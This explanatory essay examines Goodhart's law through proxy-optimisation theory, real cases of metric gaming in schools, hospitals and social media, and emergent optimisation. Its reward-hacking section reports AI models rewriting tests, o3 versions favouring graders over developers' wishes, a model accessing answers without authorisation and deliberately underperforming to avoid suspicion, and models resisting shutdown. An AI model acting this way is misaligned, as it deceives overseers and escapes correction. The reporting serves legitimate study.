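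It is hard to check in advance whether optimising a proxy will do harm. Estimating the tail of the proxy's error distribution requires observing very large errors, which are rare in any sample. Measuring the error for an option also requires knowing how well that option meets the goal, and people use a proxy because they usually don't know this.

### Penalising distance from a base model

Developers who train language models on human feedback try to limit such errors by keeping the trained model close to the base model they started from, as the penalty did in Gans's example. They usually measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the base model, then average this over the trained model's outputs. They hope the reward is accurate for the kind of text the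 base model already writes.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this hope can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the base model produces outputs with a reward above *t* with probability 1/*t*³, and the model is changed to produce them with probability 1/*t*. The average reward rises by more than 1, because each of these rare outputs has a reward above *t*. The KL divergence is only about 0.013 when *t* is 1,000, and about 0.00003 when *t* is a million. The new model is almost indistinguishable from the old one, but very occasionally it produces an output with an extremely high reward. By the same method, a model can reach any average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme rewards come from errors, and the true quality of outputs is light-tailed, the model is no more useful than before.

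The trick fails if the probability of a reward falls exponentially with its size, because the same change then produces a divergence of about 1, however large *t* is. Kwa and colleagues prove that when error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality is unbounded, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem for heavy tails shows that these useless high-reward models exist, but not that training will find them. They expect ordinary training with a fixed penalty to produce other models more often. They also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the rewards looked light-tailed. When they searched for strings that the larger model scored too highly, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13 for a gain in reward of about 0.02.

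Researchers have measured over-optimisation in language models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent, and they show that light-tailed errors would not prevent over-optimisation in that case. In their example, options of middling quality have large, normally distributed errors and all the others have none. Middling options then get almost all of the highest scores, so selecting harder for a high score still produces middling results.

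Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the goal. If a trading system's reward stops changing beyond a fixed profit or loss, the system is penalised no more for bankruptcy than for a bad day that reaches the loss limit.

### Stopping early

If optimising a proxy helps at first and does harm later, the obvious remedy is to stop before the harm begins. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop for systems that learn by trial and error. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and drew pairs of random rewards, using one reward in each pair as the goal and blends of the two as proxies. In 19.3% of the experiments, performance on the goal rose and then fell as optimisation increased, so the effect can occur without an adversary or a contrived example. The percentage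 depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate for carefully designed proxies.

They explain this geometrically, describing each way of behaving by how often it takes each action in each situation. Together, the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction through it. Training moves the system in the proxy's direction. If the goal's direction is less than 90° away, the system also does better on the goal. When the system reaches a face, it can't go straight on, so it slides along the face, and this new direction may lead away from the goal. The school reached such a face when its timetable filled up.

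If the goal's direction is at most *θ* away from the proxy's, and the system is moving at an angle *φ* to the proxy's direction, then it is moving at an angle of at most *φ* + *θ* to the goal's. The goal cannot fall until that sum passes 90°. A designer can track *φ* by measuring the proxy's gain per unit of movement. The stopping rule is to end training when that gain falls below sin *θ* times its greatest possible value. Training can continue until the gain falls to 17% of the maximum if *θ* is 10°, but has to stop at 87% if *θ* is 60°.

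In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in performance on the goal. It also lost between 10% and 44% of the attainable reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as performance on any goal within the angle could fall, even if performance on most would still improve.

The designer has to supply *θ*, and if the true angle is larger than the value supplied, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating *θ* from expert judgements of the system's behaviour. If the experts overlook a feature that the proxy omits, their estimate will be too small and the training will run too long.

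### Choosing from a trusted source

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). To address this problem, she proposed quantilisation, in which a system chooses at random among a trusted source's best options.

The method is safe to the extent that it limits how much more likely any option can become. Picking from the top 1% makes each option at most a hundred times as likely as it was under the trusted source. If one in a million of the source's plans would cause a crash, the system will pick such a plan at most once in ten thousand choices. A system that always took the highest-scoring plan might cause a crash every time.

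Demski and Garrabrant point out that somebody has to supply the trusted source, an estimate of its expected error and an acceptable level of risk. Past human decisions are a natural source, but for a new task there may be none. Estimating a one-in-a-million risk directly would require millions of observed plans and somebody able to recognise the bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) takes the threshold as given and lists a quantilising agent that sets its own threshold as an open question. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilising system has no particular reason to keep the restriction when it modifies itself or builds a successor.

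*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) replaces the fixed fraction with a worst-case method. The method considers every goal that has a given correlation with the proxy under some reference behaviour, then chooses the behaviour that does best if the least favourable of these goals is the real one. This amounts to maximising the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference.

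The penalty uses chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster than KL divergence when a system makes rare outputs common. In the power-law example with *t* at 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.013, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000. If the correlation is 0.9, the gain is about 1.6 standard deviations and the penalty is about 14, so the method rejects the change.

In five test environments, the method did better in the worst case than an earlier one that also penalised departures from the reference behaviour. But somebody still has to supply the correlation and the reference behaviour. The correlation gives no information about situations that the reference behaviour never reaches, so the guarantee covers only systems that stay within the situations it does reach.

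### Stopping when things get worse

Neth considers a less demanding approach, which he calls "chill optimization". People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things get worse, and look for a better one. They need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling, so they can do without an angle, a trusted source or a numerical measure of the goal. The Chancellor did something similar when he let £M3 overshoot in 1985.

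Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a more ambitious version, in which people keep replacing the proxy. In Neth's example, the value of the goal has begun to fall by the time the world reaches (4, 2). A small amount of budget then adds four times as much beauty as happiness, so the new proxy should reward beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the process ends at the best attainable state if people always build the proxy from the features that yield the most and the least per unit of budget, and the machine holds all the others constant.

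To follow this procedure, people must know how much every feature contributes to the goal. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that anyone who knew this could just give the machine the goal. Holding the other features constant may also be undesirable. One reviewer imagines a machine that keeps cutting back a growing tree because its height is not in the proxy.

Even the simple plan of watching a machine and stopping it depends on the machine working slowly and without waste. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine might destroy a lot of a feature the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the machine off immediately.

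Neth thinks stopping is plausible for public policy but says it is hard to notice when to stop, because the goal may depend on things nobody can measure and the damage may appear late. A fall in the goal may also have another cause, such as a natural disaster, in which case stopping would end a useful policy. Stopping an AI system also requires that people can switch it off. He notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

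## What happened when metrics became targets

To find out whether a proxy has failed in practice, researchers need to measure the goal independently of the proxy. The most informative studies did this with a supervised retest in Chicago, a comparison with Scotland for English hospitals, a survey of Twitter users, and an answer key in an experiment on a language model. People gamed some targets, other targets brought real improvements, and the English hospital regime led to both gaming and real improvements.

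### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began attaching consequences to the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam in reading and mathematics. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. If the school did not improve, the district could close it and dismiss or reassign the staff. Pupils in certain grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year. School staff had to erase stray marks and darken faint answers on the completed answer sheets before sending them in.

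Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched pupils' answers to every test question between 1993 and 2000 for signs that teachers and administrators had cheated. They looked for classes whose scores jumped and then fell back the next year, as they would if the pupils had learned nothing lasting. They also looked for improbable patterns of answers, such as fifteen pupils in a weak class all giving the same correct answers to the last and hardest questions.

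Honest classes can show either sign, but in those classes the two are almost unrelated. Jacob and Levitt measured how often both signs appeared together in classes with unremarkable answers, and used that to predict how often both should appear in classes with very suspicious answers. They found both signs together far more often than predicted. The excess was 3.4% to 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the threshold they set for each sign.

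The true rate of cheating was probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt doctored real answer sheets, changing six answers for half of a class, their method caught fewer than 60% of the cases. It wrongly flagged a simulated teacher who honestly raised scores by the same amount only 2% of the time.

In spring 2002 the district let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the ordinary exam. The table gives each group's average gain since the previous spring. The district average was 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in mathematics.

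| Classes | Reading, first test | Reading, retest | Maths, first test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains, suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Ordinary gains, suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

The classes in the bottom row kept nearly all of their gains, so their teachers had evidently taught them something. The harm is clearest in the middle row, where pupils had learned about half as much as a typical class that year, but the altered answers made their progress look normal.

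Teachers cheated in response to fairly weak incentives. The district did not close and restaff any elementary school on probation during the period. After the reform, cheating rose in low-scoring classes but not in average or high-scoring ones, where the new rules posed little threat. In classes one standard deviation below the mean, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 percentage points and the promotion policy by about 0.65, against an overall rate of 1.1%. Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat, and cheating was 65% less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to doctor two different papers.

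None of this shows that the reform failed. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies suggesting that test-based accountability can raise achievement, and they estimate that about 95% of classes did not cheat in this way. They also think secure handling of the papers, as on American college entrance exams, would stop most of this cheating cheaply. They are less hopeful about preventing gaming in general. Other researchers had found schools feeding pupils more calories on test days and suspending disruptive pupils during tests, and a district would struggle to foresee every such trick.

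### Waiting times in English hospitals

England's National Health Service (NHS) had long waiting lists for decades. From 2001 the government gave each NHS organisation a published rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 measures, with a few key targets counting most. Managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs, while managers of successful ones gained more freedom. Critics called the regime "targets and terror".

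Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, report large improvements in the official figures. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some had managed only 40% before the ratings began, but by early 2003 even the worst was close to 70%.

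Some of the improvement existed only in the records. In a third of ambulance services, investigators found evidence that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. The number of calls at these services spiked at eight minutes, with a gap just after, rather than tailing off smoothly as response times lengthened, as it did elsewhere. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of emergency calls they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

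Some hospitals cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the period when the government was measuring emergency waits. Others kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which tied up ambulances that other people needed. In 2004–05 the official share of patients dealt with within four hours was 96%, but in a survey only 77% of patients said they had been.

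In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a large hospital met its target for new eye appointments without falsifying any records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which had no target, and at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is a strong Goodhart effect of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model, since new and returning patients competed for the same doctors and the target covered only new patients.

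Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody could tell how much of the reported improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. Their evidence, mostly from scattered inquiries, shows that gaming was common enough to matter, but a collection of known abuses cannot be used to estimate the net effect of the targets.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, estimated that effect for one important target, the wait for planned hospital treatment. The government set a maximum wait of 18 months for March 2001 and announced that it would fall in steps to six months by the end of 2005. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the regime. Propper and colleagues compared the change in waits in England with the change in Scotland, assuming that the two would have been similar without the regime.

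England's average wait fell by 13 days relative to Scotland's. The longest waits fell most, by 55 days at the 90th percentile, which only one patient in ten exceeds. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2007), by the same team, estimated that the number of people waiting more than a year fell by close to 60% relative to Scotland.

The coefficients in the 2008 paper imply that England's average wait fell by only four or five days, while Scotland's rose by about eight. Most of the benefit therefore depends on the assumption that England's waits would otherwise have risen as Scotland's did. Propper and colleagues note that waits also rose in Wales and Northern Ireland.

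Propper and colleagues then looked for the damage that critics had predicted. Hospitals could have shortened waits by listing fewer patients, but additions to the list rose by 8% and planned admissions by 11%. They could have neglected emergencies or sent patients home early, but emergency admissions and lengths of stay did not change relative to Scotland. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and deaths after heart attacks by 2.1 points.

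Researchers found some manipulation of hospital waiting lists. A hospital could suspend patients who were supposedly unfit or unavailable for treatment, or remove them from the list, and neither group counted towards the target. When the share of patients about to breach the target rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by nearly 3%. Admissions also rose by just under 1%, so hospitals under pressure did treat more people.

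The suspensions probably do not explain the main result. Propper and colleagues calculated each wait from the date a doctor decided to admit the patient to the date of admission, so suspending a patient would not have shortened it. Removals are a bigger worry, because a patient who never received treatment does not appear in the data. Deaths are also a crude measure of quality, because counting them does not count the people who went blind waiting for follow-up appointments.

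The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Bevan and Hood's clearest evidence of gaming concerns ambulances and emergency departments, while Propper and colleagues studied planned admissions. For waiting lists, Bevan and Hood cite an audit of 41 hospital organisations that found deliberate misreporting at three. The same policy may have shortened waits for surgery and made ambulance statistics less reliable.

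### The rat bounty in Hanoi

Writers on perverse incentives often cite Hanoi, where in 1902 the French colonial administration paid residents to kill rats and accepted a tail as proof. People cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, and some raised rats for the bounty. The administration wanted fewer rats and used the number of tails as a proxy. In this account, its mistake was to accept tails instead of requiring whole rats.

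The plan for the city was arguably more at fault than the bounty. The French were trying to build a French city in a tropical climate, and the sewers they installed were an ideal home for rats. They then sent Vietnamese workers into those sewers to kill the rats. Even if every tail had come from a dead rat, the sewers would still have supplied more. The residents also had little reason to share the administration's ambitions for the city, so it is misleading to treat them as employees who let down a common project.

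This objection is right about the cause of the infestation, but the bounty still made the problem worse, because paying people for tails gave them a reason to breed rats. The case shows that a better proxy may be of little use if the goal is unattainable, or if the people who have to meet the target want something else.

### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted

Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how well this ranking matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each: the ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first and the ten most recent from accounts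 the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the most recent posts (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its choices of political posts less (by 0.18 standard deviations). The political posts it chose expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations). Its choices were also more hostile to the other political side and left readers feeling worse about that side.

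Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so a company that tracked only time spent would have considered the algorithm a success. Engagement was a tolerable proxy for what users wanted across all posts, but a harmful one for politics, where a much simpler rule did better.

Milli and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy, a feed of the ten posts that each user said they valued most out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other side, and it reduced hostility towards the reader's own side while leaving hostility towards the other side about the same. If the goal includes a public that can tolerate its opponents, users' stated preferences are also a proxy. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile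 posts avoided much of this problem, but it required someone to decide that hostility mattered.

The effects may not last. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual posts at one point in time, and they cite a larger experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant change in political hostility over periods of up to three months. Participants in the Twitter study were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The researchers also had few posts to re-rank, and Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them.

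### Reward hacking in language models

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on its training or test signal in ways its designers did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts cases by what the system exploits. In the simplest cases, it exploits surface features that tend to raise scores, such as length or flattery. A model may also guess the right final answer and then invent the reasoning. More capable models can exploit weaknesses in their grader or tamper with the test itself, for instance by rewriting the checks their code has to pass.

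Researchers first measured the problem carefully in models that are now old. In work from the GPT-3 period, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarising could usually move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before performance on the true objective began to fall. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A simpler way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest reward, which gives a divergence of about ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For 64 answers that is 3.2 nats. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers, so picking the best of a few dozen is mild optimisation.

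In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the true reward changes as a model is optimised against a proxy. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) summarises their finding that the true reward rises as the model moves away from its starting point, peaks and then declines, while the proxy keeps improving. The "true" reward came from another model standing in for human judges, which let the researchers score far more answers than people could have read. But it also means that they measured how one proxy departs from another. If both models shared a fault, such as overrating confident prose, the results would not reveal it.

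Sahoo and Shenk trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7. Measured against an answer key, accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50%, which is what guessing would give, to 7%.

After training, only 11% of the model's responses ended with a properly formatted yes or no, down from 90% before. The model could write at most 256 tokens, or word fragments, and the reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so the model filled the space and ran out of room for a verdict. When it did answer, it was right 66% of the time, though on only about 35 questions. A higher limit might have prevented much of the drop. The experiment is deliberately crude, since no serious developer would leave correctness out of the reward, but it shows that training on a proxy can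 largely eliminate something as basic as giving an answer if the proxy ignores it.

Commercial developers use much better rewards, but a model may still learn to pursue the grader's approval in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

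Højmark and colleagues created a conflict between what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

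| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and the model favoured the grader over the leadership each time. Across 14 coding evaluations, versions from later in training also tended to favour the grader more. The model's leanings changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to instructions in general.

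The result needs careful interpretation because the versions of o3 had not received the safety training given to released models, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents also made honesty more prominent whichever side they assigned it to, which probably lowered the rate of broken promises in both early copies. Højmark and colleagues nevertheless cite similar behaviour in newer models. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

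The usual remedy for a bad proxy is to train on more cases where the proxy and the goal favour different behaviour. Reward-seeking weakens this remedy, because a model that correctly predicts what each new grader rewards will get full marks on those cases too, and training will have nothing to penalise.

### Worn-out benchmarks

AI developers also compare their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. In SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of programming ability, models try to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests check the results. According to the research group Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI declared in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

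These faults make each other worse. If a test rejects some correct solutions, a model has to produce one the test accepts, which is easier for a model trained on the accepted solution than for one that works the problem out. Near the top of the range, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory. This can happen without cheating, because a developer that gathers training text from the internet can collect published problems by accident. Retiring the benchmark was sensible, but a replacement will become unreliable in the same way if its problems become public.

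### What separated the targets that worked

The strength of the pressure does not explain the difference. English hospital managers could lose their jobs, and waits for surgery really did improve. Chicago's penalties were milder in practice, yet some teachers altered answer sheets. The threat may even have been necessary for the hospital targets to work. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales. The main difference between the two after 2001 was what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. Propper and colleagues report that this comparison also found shorter waits in England.

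A better explanation is how hard it was to raise the score honestly compared with cheating. Hospitals received extra money and several years' notice, so they could reorganise and treat more patients. A teacher whose class was far behind in May had the answer sheets but no honest way to catch the class up by the end of the week. An ambulance service could make an eight-and-a-half-minute response count as a success by editing the record, whereas arriving sooner required more vehicles or better-placed depots.

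The timetable for surgery also removed two common reasons to hold back. The first is that a fixed limit gives a hospital no reason to do better than the limit. Because the maximum wait fell each year, a patient waiting just under one year's maximum would breach the next year's, and Propper and colleagues found no pile-up of patients at the limit. Bevan and Hood describe the second reason in Soviet factories, where managers avoided beating a target by much because planners would base the next one on their results. English hospitals knew the later targets in advance, so doing well did not make those targets harder.

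How close the proxy is to the goal also matters. Patients want shorter waits for operations for their own sake, so a hospital that actually shortened them did some good. A test score is valuable mainly as evidence of learning, and time spent on Twitter as evidence of satisfaction, so either can rise without anyone benefiting. Even the hospital targets did serious harm where they covered only part of what patients needed, as in the eye clinic.

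These explanations rest on a handful of cases. The target for surgery had nearly every advantage: money, notice, public support and a proxy close to the goal. That case therefore can't show which of them was essential. Public support may have helped by giving NHS staff a reason to cooperate, which the residents of Hanoi lacked. Propper and colleagues suggest that because most of society saw long waiting lists as a problem, the targets may have given staff a mission that they worked harder for.

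Independent checks are the easiest of these advantages to copy. Chicago's retest worked because the teachers could not handle the second set of answer sheets. But a reward-seeking model takes every test itself, so a retest will expose it only if it cannot work out what the new grader rewards.

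## Systems that optimise without a chosen objective

Somebody chose nearly every proxy described so far. Chicago's school district chose a multiple-choice test, the British government chose waiting times, and Twitter's engineers chose engagement. But competition can push a system steadily towards a quantity that nobody chose. For example, the British banks that drove up £M3 in 1972 were only competing for market share.

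In an emergent optimisation system, competition or selection among many parts keeps pushing some quantity in one direction, although nobody chose that quantity as the goal of the whole. "Emergent" here has the same meaning as in *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of the idea across the sciences: a property is emergent if a system has it but the system's individual parts do not. For example, a gold bar is shiny, but a single gold atom is not. Similarly, an economy can move towards something that no firm in it is aiming at.

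### Testing the definition

Natural selection is the best example of a system that optimises without a chosen objective. Organisms that leave more surviving offspring pass on more of their traits, so traits that help organisms reproduce become more common. Nobody chose reproduction as the goal. Selection also doesn't account for future effects, so a trait that increases reproduction now will spread even if it later destroys the species' food supply.

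A market also optimises without a chosen objective. Profitable firms expand and attract imitators, while firms that lose money shrink or close. Managers choose profit as the goal of their own firms, but nobody chose it as the goal of the economy. People usually defend markets because they think markets make people better off, and profit is at best a proxy for that.

Academic publishing is a mixed case. Universities and funders chose to use paper counts as a proxy when they appoint people and award grants. Nobody decided that science as a whole should produce as many papers as possible, but laboratories that publish more also place more of their students in jobs, and those students take the laboratory's methods with them. Journals seeking citations and universities seeking a higher ranking add to the pressure to publish.

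A social media platform contains both a designed optimiser and a system that optimises without a chosen objective. The first is the ranking algorithm, whose objective engineers wrote. The second is the competition around it, in which creators compete for attention and advertisers move their money to wherever the audience is. Creators who find an audience carry on, and others copy them. If angry posts do well, the platform will fill up with them, even though the company chose engagement as its objective and many of the creators may have had no strategy.

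Engineers who dislike what a ranking algorithm does can change the objective in its code, but a market has no written objective to change. An AI model could also develop goals that its developers never chose, but those goals would belong to one system, which might plan ahead to achieve them and which its developers could try to retrain or switch off. In an emergent optimisation system such as a market, no part has to want the result or even know about it. A large neural network also has many interacting parts, but training adjusts all of them against a signal that the developers chose, whereas each firm in a market has its own accounts to balance.

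### Why a rising quantity is not enough

GDP has risen in most countries for most of the past century, but economies may not be optimising it. Population growth and better technology would raise GDP even if no firm's survival depended on it. Almost every process increases something, so anyone who looks for a rising quantity after the fact will find one. Likewise in biology, the claim that the fittest survive is empty if "fitness" just means having survived. It has content only if someone works out which traits have brought success so far and predicts which will spread next.

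A good way to test whether a system optimises is to change what brings success and see whether the system changes direction. Natural selection passes because once doctors use an antibiotic, bacteria that resist it do better, and resistance spreads. A market passes if drinks companies cut the sugar in their products after a government taxes it. A river fails because its water flows to lower ground and nobody can change that. Another possible test is to block the usual route to a quantity and see whether it rises by a different one, but this is too generous. A river would pass, since the water in a dammed stream finds another way down.

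GDP also mostly fails as a description of what an economy optimises. If two companies merge and make more profit by producing less, GDP falls slightly, but other companies have a reason to copy them. Competition pushes profit up, and GDP usually rises with it. GDP could itself become a target if a government promoted local officials based on growth in their districts.

The stricter test for an optimisation process is more useful because it identifies systems that people can steer by changing what succeeds. The term can also be used more loosely, and some people would apply it to a flowing river.

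### Selection when nobody changes

Selection can change the average of a trait across a system even if every part of the system stays the same. The American geneticist George Price published a general formula for this in 1970. It applies to any group of organisms, firms or methods in which each member has a trait *z* and a growth factor *w*, where a *w* of 1.2 means growth of 20%. If *w̄* is the average growth factor and Δ*z* is the change within a single member, the change in the group's average is

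Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The first term is the covariance of the trait with growth, which is positive if members with more of the trait tend to grow faster. The second term averages the changes that members make in themselves, giving more weight to faster-growing members.

Suppose three equally large news publishers have accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so that the average is 0.70. Sensational stories attract readers, and the publishers grow by factors of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 respectively. The average growth factor is 1, and the covariance is (−0.2 × 0.2 + 0 × 0 + 0.2 × −0.2)/3, or about −0.027. Average accuracy therefore falls to about 0.67, though each publisher is exactly as accurate as before. If the same growth factors apply in every round, the decline continues:

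| Rounds | Share of publisher with accuracy 0.5 | Share of publisher with accuracy 0.7 | Share of publisher with accuracy 0.9 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 27% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 65% | 26% | 9% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 85% | 14% | 1.5% | 0.53 |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% | 0.51 |

No publisher has lowered its standards, but to keep the average at 0.70, every publisher would have to raise its accuracy by about 0.027 in the first round alone. Publishers are more likely to lower the average further, because those losing readers have a reason to copy the one gaining them.

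The formula also shows precisely in what sense selection optimises. If *z* is the growth factor, and each member's growth factor stays fixed, the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. The average growth factor therefore never falls, and in the example it rises from 1.00 to 1.03 after one round. The biologist R. A. Fisher proved a result of this kind for natural selection in 1930. The result holds only while conditions stay the same, and it doesn't guarantee any improvement in accuracy or other traits that people care about.

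Price's formula is an identity, true of any set of numbers, so it can't explain why inaccurate publishers grow faster. If readers cancelled their subscriptions over errors, the covariance between accuracy and growth would be positive, and the same process would make the news more accurate. Emergent optimisation does a lot of good where success depends on something people value, such as when a bakery has to sell bread that customers like.

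### Goodhart's law without a person in charge

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that Goodhart's law applies to systems without a chosen objective as well as to governments and managers. They describe every case in terms of a regulator, which has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. The regulator may be a government, a market or a population of peahens choosing mates, and neither the regulator nor the agents need to be aware of the goal.

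One example is the Virginia opossum, which can give birth to more young than it has teats. A biologist once watched 18 newborns race for 13 teats. Healthy newborns tend to win the race, so speed works as a proxy for quality. But newborn marsupials have exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak one that puts its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has developed evenly.

John and colleagues think regulators can hardly avoid proxies. Besides the difficulty of observing goals, they point out that nobody can predict every consequence of an action, and that choosing consistently between options means ranking them on a single scale. They expect pressure towards failure whenever the proxy has consequences for the agents and some ways of raising it serve the goal less well than others. The ways that take the least effort often do nothing for the goal. They also hypothesise that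 more complicated systems are likely to offer more of these ways, but say this still needs rigorous testing.

Their account of Hanoi also corrects the story's popular lesson, because insisting on whole rats would not have rescued the policy. Officials began by paying rat catchers for whole corpses, and accepted tails only once the heaps of dead rats became a nuisance. The number of corpses had grown exponentially while the rat population underground seemed unaffected.

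Pressure towards failure doesn't always lead to failure, because market selection limits how badly a firm's internal measures can go wrong. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping a single key. A company that kept paying for this would lose money to its competitors. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, doubts that anything comparable protects a society as a whole. Competition may correct a foolish bonus scheme, but it is unclear what would correct the use of profit as a proxy for welfare, because profit decides the competition.

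In one of the 20 commentaries published with John and colleagues' article, Fernández-Dols (2024) objects to calling proxies failures or successes at all. He argues that most goals are too ambiguous for any concrete measure to translate, and that a proxy "succeeds" when people in a social system are willing to keep up the illusion that it does. This objection is fair for a goal such as "good science", which scientists define differently. It is much less convincing for the English eye clinic, where patients went blind, because people could see that something had gone wrong without an exact definition of good healthcare.

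The same outcome may also be a failure for one system and a success for another, which makes failure harder to define. John and colleagues treat addiction as a proxy failure in which drugs trigger dopamine, one of the brain's signals of value, without providing anything of value. The drug user's long-term plans suffer, but the dopamine system is responding as it normally does. Natural selection has no goal in the ordinary sense either. John and colleagues admit that their language is anthropomorphic and defend it as concise. Price's formula avoids the problem because it contains no goal. People can use it to predict what will happen to accuracy, then decide whether they object to the result.

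A tourist who picks the busiest restaurant is also using a proxy, and it rarely goes wrong, because the other diners gain nothing by misleading tourists. This is consistent with John and colleagues' conditions, but it shows that whether a proxy fails depends heavily on whether the agents have something to gain. Another commentary, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (2024), argues that a varied and changing pool of agents reduces the problem.

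There is also a more basic disagreement about how many unreliable proxies survive selection. Many biologists assume that a signal that has lasted, such as a bird's red plumage, must be a reliable sign of health, because animals that fell for unreliable signals would have died out. Some economists similarly infer that fixed wages must suit the firms that pay them. John and colleagues reply that both inferences assume selection has finished. Some male birds have evolved feather structures that make them look more colourful without extra pigment, and females can't always tell the difference. A proxy's survival is therefore weak evidence that it works, at least where conditions keep changing.

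### When the competitors care about the goal

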